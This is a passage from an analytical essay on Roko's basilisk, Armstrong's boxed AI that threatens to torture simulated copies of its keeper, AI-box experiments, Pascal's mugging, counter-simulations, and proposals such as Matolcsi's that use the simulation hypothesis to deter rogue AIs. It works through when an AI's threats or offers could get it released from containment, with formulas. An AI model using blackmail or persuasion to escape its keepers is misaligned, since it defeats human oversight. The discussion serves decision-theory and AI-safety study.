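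The people the AI wanted to influence might be long dead by the time it existed, so it would need simulations of them. In a 2021 version of its article *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, describes the AI as first simulating a person to predict what they would do, then punishing the simulation for it to influence the original. According to the article, Roko didn't use Armstrong's step of asking readers how they knew they weren't the simulation. Without that step, the threat can't influence a selfish person who regards copies as other people. Either way, the AI would have to reconstruct the dead from whatever records they had left.

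Roko also suggested an escape, which explains the post's title. On the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. Someone who bought a lottery ticket, firmly intending to donate any winnings, would therefore win in some branch and donate the money there. His more serious conclusion was that nobody should build an AI that could use such threats.

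### The deletion and the replies

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments within four hours, and banned the topic for more than five years. The bibliography of the anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* dates his reply to 24 July 2010. In it he wrote that thinking in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give them a motive to follow through. He also said that people should accept beneficial trades with such distant agents but "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". (*Acausal* here means that neither party can physically affect the other.)

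Yudkowsky's capital letters and the ban led many outsiders to think he believed the argument. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. He was indignant that Roko had promptly published an idea he thought would get its readers tortured. Yudkowsky also worried that some variant might work, and since no reader could benefit from learning of one, he saw no reason to leave the post up. Roko had reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute was having terrible nightmares about such a punishment. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

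Most of the forum's commenters objected that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because doing so couldn't change the past. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the most obvious obstacle but doesn't think it is enough. The objection relies on causal decision theory, and many of that theory's critics deny that rational agents must betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, an agent can have reason to use resources on an action that can no longer cause any benefit, and the objection fails.

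Yudkowsky's own objection concerns what people can know about a future AI, and it is harder to answer. Such an AI can gain by punishing people only if their choices today depend on whether it really will. Suppose Roko's readers imagine a vengeful AI and donate out of fear. They would imagine the same thing whether or not the eventual AI punished anyone, so it would get the donations either way and gain nothing by punishing. For the punishment to make a difference, they would need to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would follow through or was bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to give a future AI this incentive, even on purpose.

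The remaining reply is to commit credibly, in advance, never to give in to blackmail. The Alignment Forum's page recommends this because blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone who won't give in. It adds that nobody has yet formally worked out how to define a stable arrangement free of blackmail. Nor has anyone shown that a follower of timeless decision theory would give in.

### What the forum believed

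Journalists and other websites have often reported that LessWrong's users accepted the basilisk. Rob Bensinger corrected this in 2015 in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Other users had promptly rejected Roko's main points, but the ban then stopped them from explaining their views, so outsiders had to guess from the deletion what users believed. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* described the users as "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed the argument.

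Bensinger also corrected the common story that the basilisk was a way to raise money for AI research. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Sites that called the argument a fundraising device gave no example of anyone using it that way. RationalWiki accepts that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, though it says they advocate almost all of its premises.

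A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 72 per cent said no, 5 per cent said yes, and 23 per cent said yes but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. The respondents chose to take part and answered six years after the post, so the figures are weak evidence of what people thought in 2010. They do show that the argument's general acceptance among readers is a myth, although just over a quarter said it was correct, most of them with that qualification. About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety about the argument, but few had worried for more than an hour.

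### If the AI knows that Dave will pull the plug

In the discussion under Armstrong's story, Yudkowsky said that he would always press the reset button. His reasoning was that an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would also know that he shuts down any AI that threatens him, and so would see no point in making the threat. If an AI threatened him anyway, pressing the button might not save the copies, since the AI might already have tortured them.

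If someone with this policy hears the threat anyway, that may be because the AI can't simulate him, in which case it has no accurate copies of him. He may instead be in a trial run that the AI is using to find out how he reacts. Or the AI may have committed itself to threatening everyone, including people who will refuse.

Another user argued that this last possibility undermines Yudkowsky's reply. Dave's resolve won't deter an AI that has already committed to threatening people, whatever they have resolved to do. The advantage seems to go to whichever side makes its commitment known first. In a related thread, someone objected that the two commitments differ, because a commitment to threaten people who never yield doesn't achieve its purpose.

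A simple calculation shows how far that objection goes. Let $G$ be the AI's gain from escaping, $C$ the cost of punishing one refusal, and $f$ the probability that a keeper gives in. If the AI simulates keepers first and threatens only those who will yield, its average gain is $fG$. If it threatens everyone and keeps its word, its average gain is

$$fG-(1-f)C.$$

With the same $f$, threatening everyone is always worse for the AI unless every keeper yields. It can pay only if the commitment itself frightens some keepers into yielding who would otherwise have refused. If none would have yielded before, the commitment pays when

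$$f>\frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If the AI gains a thousand times as much by escaping as it loses by carrying out one punishment, it needs to frighten only one keeper in 1,001 into releasing it to break even. A policy of refusal therefore deters the AI only if nearly all keepers follow it, or if the AI can tell which of them do.

Real people sometimes give in. In AI-box experiments, one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another, the keeper, to release it. LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* says that Yudkowsky ran five, that the keeper had to listen for at least two hours, and that the transcripts aren't public. A commenter on Bensinger's post reported secondhand that a keeper in one experiment yielded to an argument like Armstrong's.

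### Why check a commitment that hurts you?

Dave will fear the AI's commitment only if he believes it. Wei Dai asked why any human or AI would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit. Dave could refuse to look at the AI's proof. Even if he looked, he might not understand it, or might miss a flaw that the AI had planted.

Someone replied that the AI may already have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. Dai asked what would make him believe the AI had made that commitment rather than the opposite one. If the AI offered a second proof to show this, he could decline to read that too.

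Dai's question is puzzling because Dave can benefit from inspecting the AI's code but be harmed by the AI's expectation that he will. Once the program is fixed, an accurate inspection can only help a selfish Dave, who can yield in time if the commitment is real and safely refuse if it is a bluff. But an AI that expects its keepers to inspect its code has a reason to make the commitment real. Dave would therefore do better to be known as someone who doesn't look, provided he also refuses threats he hasn't verified. If he yields to unverified threats, as a frightened thirder might, the AI can bluff. Armstrong rules out this defence by stipulating that Dave already knows the AI is trustworthy.

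If the AI has committed to punishing refusal and Dave has committed to refusing, both of them lose. The AI spends computing power on the torture and stays in the box, and the copies suffer. Yudkowsky proposes a way to discourage such standoffs, which he illustrates with an ultimatum game over ten dollars. If he thinks five dollars each is fair and the other player demands six, he agrees with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than five dollars on average, which is worse than asking for five.

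Suppose Dave thinks the AI deserves nothing for threatening him, and gives in with probability $x$. The AI gains nothing on average if $xG\le(1-x)C$, so $x$ can be at most $C/(G+C)$, or one in 1,001 on the earlier figures. Under this rule, Dave refuses almost every time. The rule deters only an AI that works it out before committing itself, and real AIs or real keepers may not reason so carefully.

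### Whether Dave can check that the copies exist

One user suggested that Dave test the AI by telling it to hurt him for one minute, right now, in a way that a boxed AI couldn't. He would release the AI if it succeeded and delete it if it failed. The AI can't hurt the original Dave through a text terminal, but it could easily hurt a copy.

Dave won't learn from the test whether he is the original or a copy, because the AI has good reason not to hurt the copies. If the copies felt pain and the original didn't, each would know which he was, and the threat depends on neither knowing. For the same reason, the AI can't give the copies any other sign of its power unless the original sees it too. It can show the original only text, which can't prove that there are conscious people inside the computer.

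If the machine is too small to run the copies, inspecting it can give Dave evidence that they don't exist, but an inspection can't easily confirm that they do. Large amounts of memory and electricity would show only that the AI is computing something. To find out whether the copies are part of that computation, he would have to understand the program and know which programs are conscious.

The AI's punishment is also hard to check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies "ex post verifiable" commitments, which are promises whose breach can be detected. The original can't verify torture inside a sealed computer, because the copies can't tell anyone outside whether it happened. The AI therefore has less reason to keep its word.

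AIs might find it easier to trust one another. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* recounts, early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs could read each other's source code or have a trusted third party check it. Dave can't inspect the AI's code, so he has to rely on its designers. Their assurance that it is honest is less comforting once it has threatened to torture him, because they presumably didn't intend the threat and could be wrong about its honesty too.

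### Offers

Instead of threatening the copies, the AI could promise them a reward for releasing it. An offer benefits people who accept and does no harm to the rest, while a threat leaves people who refuse worse off than if the AI had ignored them. In the discussion of Armstrong's story, Yudkowsky thought the right policy was obviously to ignore blackmail and respond to offers that benefit both sides, though he wasn't sure how to derive it. Others are more likely to threaten someone known to yield, and to make offers to someone known to keep agreements.

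The two can be hard to tell apart. One commenter imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. If it began the torture to gain leverage, Dave should refuse to pay. But if it began because it enjoys torture, it would have hurt them anyway, so its offer to stop is a real improvement. A useful test is whether the AI would still have tortured them if it had known nobody would pay. Dave may have no way to find out, and an AI that wants payment will claim to enjoy torture.

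Threats and offers are even harder to tell apart when they are made to copies, because it isn't clear what it would mean for the AI to ignore them. Suppose the AI says that it will give copies a long and happy life if they release it, and switch them off if they don't. This is an offer compared with never having existed, but a threat compared with going on living.

A promised reward is as hard to believe as a threatened punishment, because once the copies have chosen, carrying out either uses resources and changes nothing. A successful promise can also take more resources to carry out than a successful threat. If 99 per cent of three million copies agree, the AI has 30,000 copies to punish under a threat but 2.97 million to reward under a promise. It therefore has more reason to break its word after a successful promise than after a successful threat.

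On the other hand, Dave has good reason to help verify a promise. If he wants the deal, he benefits if the AI can commit to it, so Dai's puzzle doesn't arise. He can also bargain. A commenter on Bensinger's post joked that anyone who helps the basilisk out of fear has made a bad trade, and should demand a vast reward for a small, half-hearted effort.

An honest AI that meant well could promise to treat humanity well after its release. If Dave knows that the AI never lies, this promise would be a much better argument than a threat of torture. The AI threatened him instead, which suggests that it couldn't truthfully make the promise.

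The most credible source of rewards is a simulator that wants people to be happy, since it would enjoy keeping its word. But it might well reward the copies that refused too, in which case its rewards would give nobody a reason to obey. The benevolent superintelligence in Alexander's essay faces the same difficulty as the basilisk, because it has to treat people differently according to how they lived when doing so can no longer improve their conduct. People who lived well because they vaguely hoped for a reward would have done so whether or not they received one.

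## Rival simulators and unknown standards of judgement

Someone who suspects that a simulator is watching, but has received no message from it, has to guess what it would reward. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that even such a vague suspicion might give people a reason to behave well.

### From possible judges to moral ones

Bostrom suggests that reality may have many levels, because people in a simulation might run simulations of their own. Simulators resemble gods to the people they simulate, because they made the world those people see, can break its physical laws and can watch everything in it. But the simulators may be simulated too, and their own simulators could punish them. No civilisation can be sure that it lives at the bottom level, which nobody simulates, so each has a selfish reason to act morally. Bostrom adds that each one's reason strengthens everybody else's, in a "truly virtuous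 circle", presumably because simulators who fear judgement are more likely to treat good people well.

The circle can amplify a moral standard, but it can't create one. Let $b$ be the share of simulators that would reward good conduct even if nobody could judge them, and $p$ the total share that reward it. Suppose fear of judgement adds simulators in proportion to $p$, so that $p=b+cp$ for some $c$ below one. Then

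$$p=\frac{b}{1-c}.$$

If $b$ is 1 per cent and $c$ is one half, $p$ is 2 per cent. If $b$ is zero, so is $p$. The formula applies equally to any other standard, so a hierarchy in which everyone tried to amuse the level below would be as stable as one in which everyone tried to be good.

Simulators might judge people by how entertaining they are rather than how morally they act. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) suspects, based on the simulations people make today, that the vast majority of historical simulations would be for storytelling and entertainment. He imagines a simulation of a single party at the turn of the millennium, where somebody from the future has come for fun. A simulated guest who wanted to live as long as possible should keep that visitor happy and discourage everyone from leaving. The guest would have little reason to save for retirement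 or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation covers only the party. Hanson generally advises people to be dramatic, stay interesting to famous people (whom visitors may be playing), live more for today and care less about others.

He also considers descendants who like to "play a moral God". He recommends living in a way they would praise, but remarks that people willing to play God could hardly put much emphasis on humility. The only standards that matter here are those of beings prepared to create people, deceive them about where they are and then punish them. Many beings whose morality we would admire might refuse to do that, so most judges might be unkind even if most advanced civilisations were kind.

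Some simulators wouldn't judge anyone. *Our Reality*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that our simulator is probably a "paperclip maximiser", an AI whose goal has no value to humans. It would simulate species like ours to find out what rival AIs it might meet as it spread through space. The post offers the simulator's indifference to suffering as an explanation of why there is so much. Such a simulator would end the run once it knew what kind of AI we had built, however well people had behaved. One commenter suggested pausing AI development so that the simulator would have to wait. Another said he would do much the same whether or not he was simulated, because a useful simulation would have the same physics as the real world.

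Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives reasons why the "cosmic host" might agree on a standard. The host is whatever beings have the dominant preferences at the largest scale, whether simulators, alien civilisations or gods. Their values might converge as they mature, or they might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies might support a common rule, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Bostrom thinks that if such norms exist, we have moral as well as selfish reasons to respect them, much as a traveller should leave the window open if everyone else in the sleeping compartment has asked for it. But he allows that the host may have no common standard and that its members may work against one another.

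*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from 2026, lists the idea's assumptions. The beings that make up the host must be rational in some useful sense, able to coordinate, and concerned about the cosmos as a whole. Some of their preferences must also be binding or prudent for us to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The critique distinguishes a norm, which lasts because many agents expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule with negligible loss to itself. It leaves simulations aside, but by its definition a simulator's rule over the people it simulates would usually be domination. Those people might be wise to obey, but the simulator's power alone wouldn't make obedience right.

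A person who wanted to act as if judged in a simulation would also have to find out the standard of judgement. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that ordinary scientific study of our world is our best guide to how simulators have set it up, and that the simulation hypothesis shouldn't make us "go crazy". Such study has not shown that the universe systematically rewards the good. If anyone is judging us, the rewards probably come later, where we can't observe them.

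### Opposite judges

Pascal's wager raises the same difficulty. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who thinks God might exist should try to believe, because even a small chance of heaven is worth more than anything on Earth. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could use the same argument just as well. Later critics imagined a god who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", from a 1983 work by Martin, who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

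Craig Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* shows that the mere possibility of an opposite judge isn't enough to defeat the wager. Suppose one lottery ticket wins if a marble drawn from an urn is any of 999,999 black ones, and another wins only if it is the single white one. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anybody would choose the first. Duncan therefore treats heaven as an enormous but finite prize. Believing is then better, for practical purposes, only if a god who rewards belief is more probable than one who rewards doubt. He thinks nobody can tell which is more probable. Scripture may provide slight evidence for the first, but a god who rewarded people for respecting a lack of evidence would be less unjust than one who rewarded them for ignoring it.

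The same calculation works for simulators. Suppose a woman finds a wallet full of cash and suspects that she is in a simulation. One possible simulator rewards people who return lost wallets with extra days of happy life. Another finds honesty dull and rewards people who keep them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be her credences that she is in a run controlled by each, $R_1$ and $R_2$ the rewards, and $v$ what she would otherwise gain by keeping the wallet, all measured in happy days. She should return it when

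$$p_1R_1-p_2R_2>v.$$

| Chance of the simulator that rewards honesty | Its reward in days | Chance of the simulator that rewards theft | Its reward in days | Expected gain from honesty in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 million | 0 |
| 2 in a million | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 1 in a million | 30 million | −20 |
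| 2 in a million | 10 million | 1 in a million | 30 million | −10 |

In the first row, the simulators' rewards cancel out, and she should act as if she had never heard of simulations. The simulators give her a reason to act differently only if one is more probable or offers a larger reward. Larger rewards make the comparison harder. If both simulators offered a trillion days, a difference of one in a trillion between their probabilities would change the expected reward by a day, and nobody can estimate such probabilities even roughly.

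For some acts, it is hard to believe that the possible rewards and punishments from rival simulators cancel exactly. A being that cares about people has a motive to reward kindness, while few beings would value cruelty for its own sake. This slightly favours ordinary decency, though most people already have better reasons to practise it. It doesn't help with choices such as whether to release a particular AI, because a simulator could easily want either outcome.

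A simulator might also dislike people who behave well in the hope of a reward. Hanson suggests that a simulation may end if too many of the people in it become confident that they are simulated, though he thinks it should be safe for about as many people to say they are simulated as said so in the real history. Bostrom warned in 2024 that a cosmic host may judge how we reach a decision as well as what we decide, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". The woman who returned the wallet for the sake of ten million happy days might then be judged badly for her motive.

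Judges who would punish the opposite behavior are less of a problem for Armstrong's AI, because it has told Dave what it will punish and nobody has told him they will punish the opposite. If the AI is truthful, an imaginary rival with no known copies of Dave matters little by comparison. If Dave has good reason to doubt the AI, a different problem arises.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a mugger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill people. The number of victims has more digits than the universe has atoms. In Bostrom's later, gentler version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doubts that he will, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Pascal hands over the wallet when the offer reaches a thousand quadrillion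 happy days.

The trick, known as *Pascal's mugging*, works whenever the victim's credence in the offer falls more slowly than the offer grows. The mugger needs no evidence and can repeat the trick on the same victim.

Armstrong's AI can threaten to torture more copies of Dave, but how well this works depends on what Dave cares about and how he reasons. Let $q$ again be his credence that the AI makes $N$ copies, and $T$ the harm that torture does to each. A selfish halfer's credence in being a copy can't exceed $q$, so his expected loss from refusing is less than $qT$, however large $N$ is. To frighten him, the AI has to make the torture longer or worse. An impartial Dave who is choosing one rule for himself and all his copies has to consider an expected loss of $qNT$, which grows with every copy. A selfish thirder is also vulnerable to the threat of more copies.

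One proposed remedy is a *bounded utility function*, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be rated. Suppose an impartial Dave rates nothing as more than a thousand times as bad as releasing the AI. He would then not give in to a threat that has less than one chance in a thousand of being real, however many victims it involves. The drawback is that extra victims hardly count near the limit, so he would rate the torture of a trillion people as almost as bad as the torture of ten trillion.

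A limit on utility doesn't protect the selfish thirder, because adding copies raises his credence that he is one of them without changing his possible fate. He still gives in when $qNT>L$. On the earlier figures of forty good years against a thousand years of torture, neither outcome is near a reasonable limit. Even if he thinks there is only one chance in $10^{15}$ that the AI is telling the truth, a threat to make more than forty trillion copies is enough to make him give in.

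Discounting improbable claims protects both kinds of reasoner. Hanson proposed the best-known discount in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He suggested that the more people a stranger claims to be able to hurt, the less likely the stranger is to have that power. Suppose Dave's credence falls in proportion to the number of copies, so that $q=k/N$ for some small $k$. Then the impartial expected loss $qNT$ is $kT$ and the thirder's odds of being a copy are $k$ to one, however large $N$ is, so the AI gains nothing by adding copies.

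Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, calls this "leverage penalty" the most popular answer in the original discussion. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applied it would have to reject theories on which we can affect vast numbers of people, even when the evidence for them looked overwhelming. If an engineer showed Dave a planet-sized computer and a working emulation of his brain, Dave should take a threat to run a trillion copies seriously. Under a strict penalty, he might still have to dismiss the threat.

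### Copies against copies

Unlike the gods in the wager, simulators can change the odds that a person is in their power by simulating more people. A *counter-simulation* is a run made to offset another simulator's threat by attaching the opposite reward or punishment to the same choice.

Elga describes a contest between rival simulators at the end of his paper on Dr. Evil, whose enemies send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil could have prepared by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and each due to be tortured if it *did* surrender. After reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains, and so he would refuse to surrender. His enemies could have prevented this by making thousands of brains that would be tortured for refusing,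 and he could have responded with millions of his own. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the Earth's fate might depend on a "brain race".

Suppose Dr. Evil has $D$ brains, his enemies have $P$, both sides threaten equal torture $T$, and surrendering would cost the original $L$. He is equally likely to be any of the $D+P+1$ candidates, so if he is selfish he should refuse when

$$DT+L>PT.$$

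One brain in a vat is enough to offset one enemy duplicate. If the defence works, none of his own brains surrenders, so he never has to torture any of them.

Dr. Evil has to build the brains before the message comes and relay it to every vat as he reads it, so that the brains stay like him. He must also believe that they exist. An anonymous referee objected that his only evidence for the brains is his memory of making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should conclude that he is the man who made them. Elga replies that this memory, like his others, shows what Dr. Evil did but not who is remembering it.

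A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar defence for Dave, with rewards instead of torture. Dave would promise that if he ever built a superintelligent AI, he would have it colonise space and spend much of a galaxy's resources on simulating copies of him in his present situation. Each copy that refused to release the boxed AI would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. A computer confined to a box about a metre across could never run that many copies.

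If it is certain that $D$ copies will receive a reward worth $R$ and $N$ copies will face torture for refusing, a selfish Dave should refuse when $DR+L>NT$. Suppose the torture is a thousand times as bad as the reward is good. Three billion happy copies would then offset Armstrong's three million tortured ones. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate all three billion for a thousand years each in at most about ten microseconds. The commenter conceded that the defence fails for someone who thinks suffering matters incomparably more than happiness.

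However, Dave doesn't own such a computer. Let $r$ be the chance that he will one day control one and keep his promise. For a thirder, only the expected number of rewarded copies, $rD$, matters, so Dave can make up for a low $r$ by promising more copies. A halfer's credence in being a rewarded copy can't rise above $r$. If $r$ is 10 per cent and the AI's copies certainly exist, a halfer with nothing else at stake should refuse only if the reward is at least about nine times as good as the torture is bad, no matter how many copies Dave promises to reward.

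The promise is also hard to believe for the same reason as the AI's threat. Once Dave had won, creating the copies would change nothing and would put billions of people through five minutes of terror. Another commenter pointed out that other AIs with the same goals might run and punish copies on the boxed AI's behalf.

### Rescuing copies from other simulators

A benevolent simulator might instead try to rescue people whom another simulator is torturing, even if it can't reach them. In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin proposes that it do this by creating copies of them. Suppose a malevolent AI in a distant universe is torturing a woman. The benevolent AI creates a thousand copies of her as she would be a moment later. The copies remember the pain but no longer feel it. If she is equally likely to become any of her possible successors, her chance of relief is 1,000 in 1,001. If the malevolent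 AI continues, the benevolent one does the same for the next moment. Even with only one rescued copy at each step, her chance of still being in the original torture after ten steps would be one in 1,024.

In an earlier version, the benevolent AI copied the moment of suffering. Reviewers rejected this because it would have created new victims in order to save them, and Turchin agrees.

The proposal requires a theory of personal identity on which someone in another universe who merely has the right memories is as much the woman's next moment as the person still in pain. Turchin's AI also can't know who is suffering, so it generates minds at random and shares the work with similar AIs elsewhere. If an emulation takes 1.3 petabytes, the number of possible files of that size has about three quadrillion digits. Turchin assumes that everything possible exists somewhere, and the proposal wouldn't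 work in a much smaller reality.

Even with these assumptions, Turchin's method might change what the victim should expect, but it doesn't reduce the pain. On Bostrom's view that two brains in the same state have two experiences, every second of torture in the malevolent AI's computer still takes place, and the benevolent AI has only added happy people who remember some of it. Turchin thinks a victim unsure about the philosophy could still give the method a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, which is better than the odds of many cancer treatments.

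The malevolent AI could also fight back by making more copies of its own. Turchin answers that malevolent AIs are rare, arising from unlikely errors, while benevolent ones might have a million times as much computing power and would cooperate. But he recognizes that an attacker could pick one victim at random and devote all its computing power to that person. The defender doesn't know whom to protect. If it spread a millionfold advantage evenly over even just the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived, it would have only one hundred-thousandth of the attacker's computing power for the chosen victim. Turchin also warns against making an AI adopt the plan before the AI has proved benevolent, since a mistake could create the suffering the plan was meant to cure.

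Another proposal from LessWrong is to build simulations in which new people, rather than copies of anyone in particular, live ordinary lives and then enjoy a long, pleasant afterlife. The hope is that building them would give humanity evidence that it already lives in one. Bostrom's paper supports part of this reasoning, because he says that if we created ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we were simulated ourselves. It doesn't follow that our simulators would have added an afterlife.

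A follower of causal decision theory would say that building such simulations can't give the builders an afterlife, because whether they are in a simulation is already settled. Evidential decision theory may recommend building them as good news, but in the same way that it would recommend that Susan give up smoking. A person could still want to build the simulations for the sake of the people who would live in them.

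Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that if most simulated experience takes place in the afterlife, we should expect to be there already. If each simulated person spent eighty years on Earth and then eight thousand in paradise, only about 1 per cent of their life would look like ours. This counts against the hypothesis if we should treat ourselves as a random moment of experience, but not if we should treat ourselves as a random person, because everyone in the simulation starts on Earth.

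Both schemes would weaken a threat, but neither is a guide to how to choose. If copies that refuse the boxed AI can expect rescue, $T$ is smaller and Dave has less reason to give in. But he gets no extra reward for refusing, because the rescuers would save him whatever he did.

### Whether the race can end

Elga's brain race has no natural end, since any number of brains can be exceeded by a larger one. A deadline wouldn't end it either, because a simulator could run more copies of Dave's five minutes a million years after he had chosen, and those copies would feel just as he does now. To know whether refusing was safe, Dave would have to estimate what every present and future simulator will do to people in his position.

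Duncan discusses a similar worry about the wager, that rival sects might compete by promising ever better heavens. He avoids it by using his large number only to express that heaven is incomparably good, so no sect gains by naming a larger one. Simulators can't avoid the problem this way, because their copies are real and one side can have more of them than the other. But making copies takes resources, so the race could stop when one side ran out or saw that it couldn't win.

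If the two sides were equally matched, their threats would cancel out, and Dr. Evil would refuse to surrender for the sake of his plan, as if neither side had built anything. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand not to start, perhaps under a common rule like the one Bostrom imagines among powerful beings. But each side might be unable to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

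Dave could remove the reason for the race without an agreement between the simulators. If they knew that he would choose as if there were no copies, neither side could change his answer by making more of them. A simulator that enjoyed punishing people might still do so, and Dave would have to keep to his policy while believing that he was probably one of the copies.

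## The same argument applied to AI systems

Like Dave, who can't be sure that he is outside the box, an AI can't be sure that its world is real, because somebody else could be inventing the inputs it learns from. In 2007, more than two years before Armstrong published his story, Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people might use this doubt to restrain an AI they had no other power over.

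### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

Nelson imagines that in 2040, researchers either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the Earth into computer hardware and kill everyone as a side effect.

Nelson would announce in 2007 that if the friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations the rogue AI would have had. The copy would run until it thought it was about to decide humanity's fate. If it attacked, Nelson would unplug it before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly and found a harmless way to calculate, he would let it finish. A rogue AI that had read the whole internet would know about this promise and couldn't tell whether it was living in 2040 or in the later simulation.

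The threat can work even if the AI thinks it is probably real, because sparing humanity would cost it so little. In a version with a particular kind of AI, Nelson sets the value of a complete takeover at 1 and of a takeover that spares people at 0.999. Suppose a simulated AI gets 0.999 if it spares them and nothing if it doesn't. With a credence of $p$ in being simulated, it should spare them when

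$$0.999>1-p,$$

or when $p$ is above one in a thousand.

Nelson makes the copy only if the rogue AI was never released, so the original and the copy never exist in the same possible world, and Elga's indifference principle doesn't apply. If there is only one copy, the AI's credence in being that copy is its credence that the friendly AI came first and Nelson kept his word. Halfers and thirders would agree on this credence.

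The AI doesn't have to be conscious either, because its goal concerns a calculation and not how anything feels. In a later discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that a simulated AI should care only about what happens outside the simulation. Another answered that real hardware still performs any calculation done inside a simulation. This is a good answer for Nelson's AI, but it wouldn't work for an AI whose goal was to make paperclips, because simulating paperclips doesn't produce real ones.

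Nelson doubted the plan would succeed. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the simulation hypothesis, or its designers might have built in the assumption that it wasn't simulated. Or its goal might refer only to things outside any simulation. Another critic suggested that the AI could alter itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. That leads to the same contest of precommitments as the one between Dave and his AI. Nelson admitted that people would dismiss the argument as idiotic if somebody tried it on them, but he wondered whether an AI would.

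Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, a later and more elaborate version of the idea, addresses the AI directly. It says the AI is probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and tests whether the AI is benevolent to humans.

### One planet for ten

David Matolcsi's version, published on LessWrong in 2024, uses an offer instead of a threat. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and goes on to settle much of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI and watch what happens when an AI takes over in one of them. If that AI prevents other dangerous AIs and changes its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise they stop it and give it at most a computer to live on.

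An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up one planet by sparing the Earth in base reality, the world outside any simulation. In one of Matolcsi's simulations, it gains ten. With a credence of $p$ in being simulated, it should spare the Earth when

$$10p>1-p,$$

or when $p$ is above 1/11. If $p$ is one half, sparing the Earth gains it 4.5 planets on average.

To see what determines $p$, let $s$ be the share of civilisations like ours that keep control of their AI, $M$ the number of simulations that each of those runs, and $R$ the number of planets it pays per simulation. For every $1-s$ real takeovers there are $sM$ simulated ones. An AI that thinks itself equally likely to be any of these should spare the Earth when $sMR>1-s$, or

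$$MR>\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The left-hand side is the total that each successful civilisation pays.

| Share of civilisations that succeed | Planets each must pay in total |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than 1 |
| 1 in 10 | More than 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 999 |
| 1 in $2^{75}$ | More than $3.8\times10^{22}$ |

The last row comes from an objection by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares suspects that facts we don't yet know may already have largely settled our fate. If success would take 75 lucky coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the few branches of reality that survived could barely get one star for the others by trading everything they owned. Matolcsi replies that the relevant $s$ needn't be the chance of success from today. It could include civilisations that split from ours 200 years ago, provided they were similar enough to think of making the same offer.

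The formula also implies that a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each have the same effect as one simulation with a reward of ten million. Several critics concluded that running so many simulations was pointless. Matolcsi agrees that the number makes no difference to an AI that maximises its expected number of planets, but he would still run them in case the AI reasons more like a human and responds to the thought that it is probably simulated. Adding simulations might not influence a halfer, though. If there is only one civilisation and the AI doesn't know whether it succeeded, a halfer's $p$ can't rise above $s$, so the simulators would have to raise the reward instead.

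### Objections to the offer

Matolcsi thinks the AI is unlikely to see through the simulation, because the simulators would be far more advanced than the young AI and could control its sensors and even its thoughts. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could use real planets under a false sky. He also tells the AI not to investigate, and it loses the ten planets if it starts testing whether it is simulated before it has made the required change to its code.

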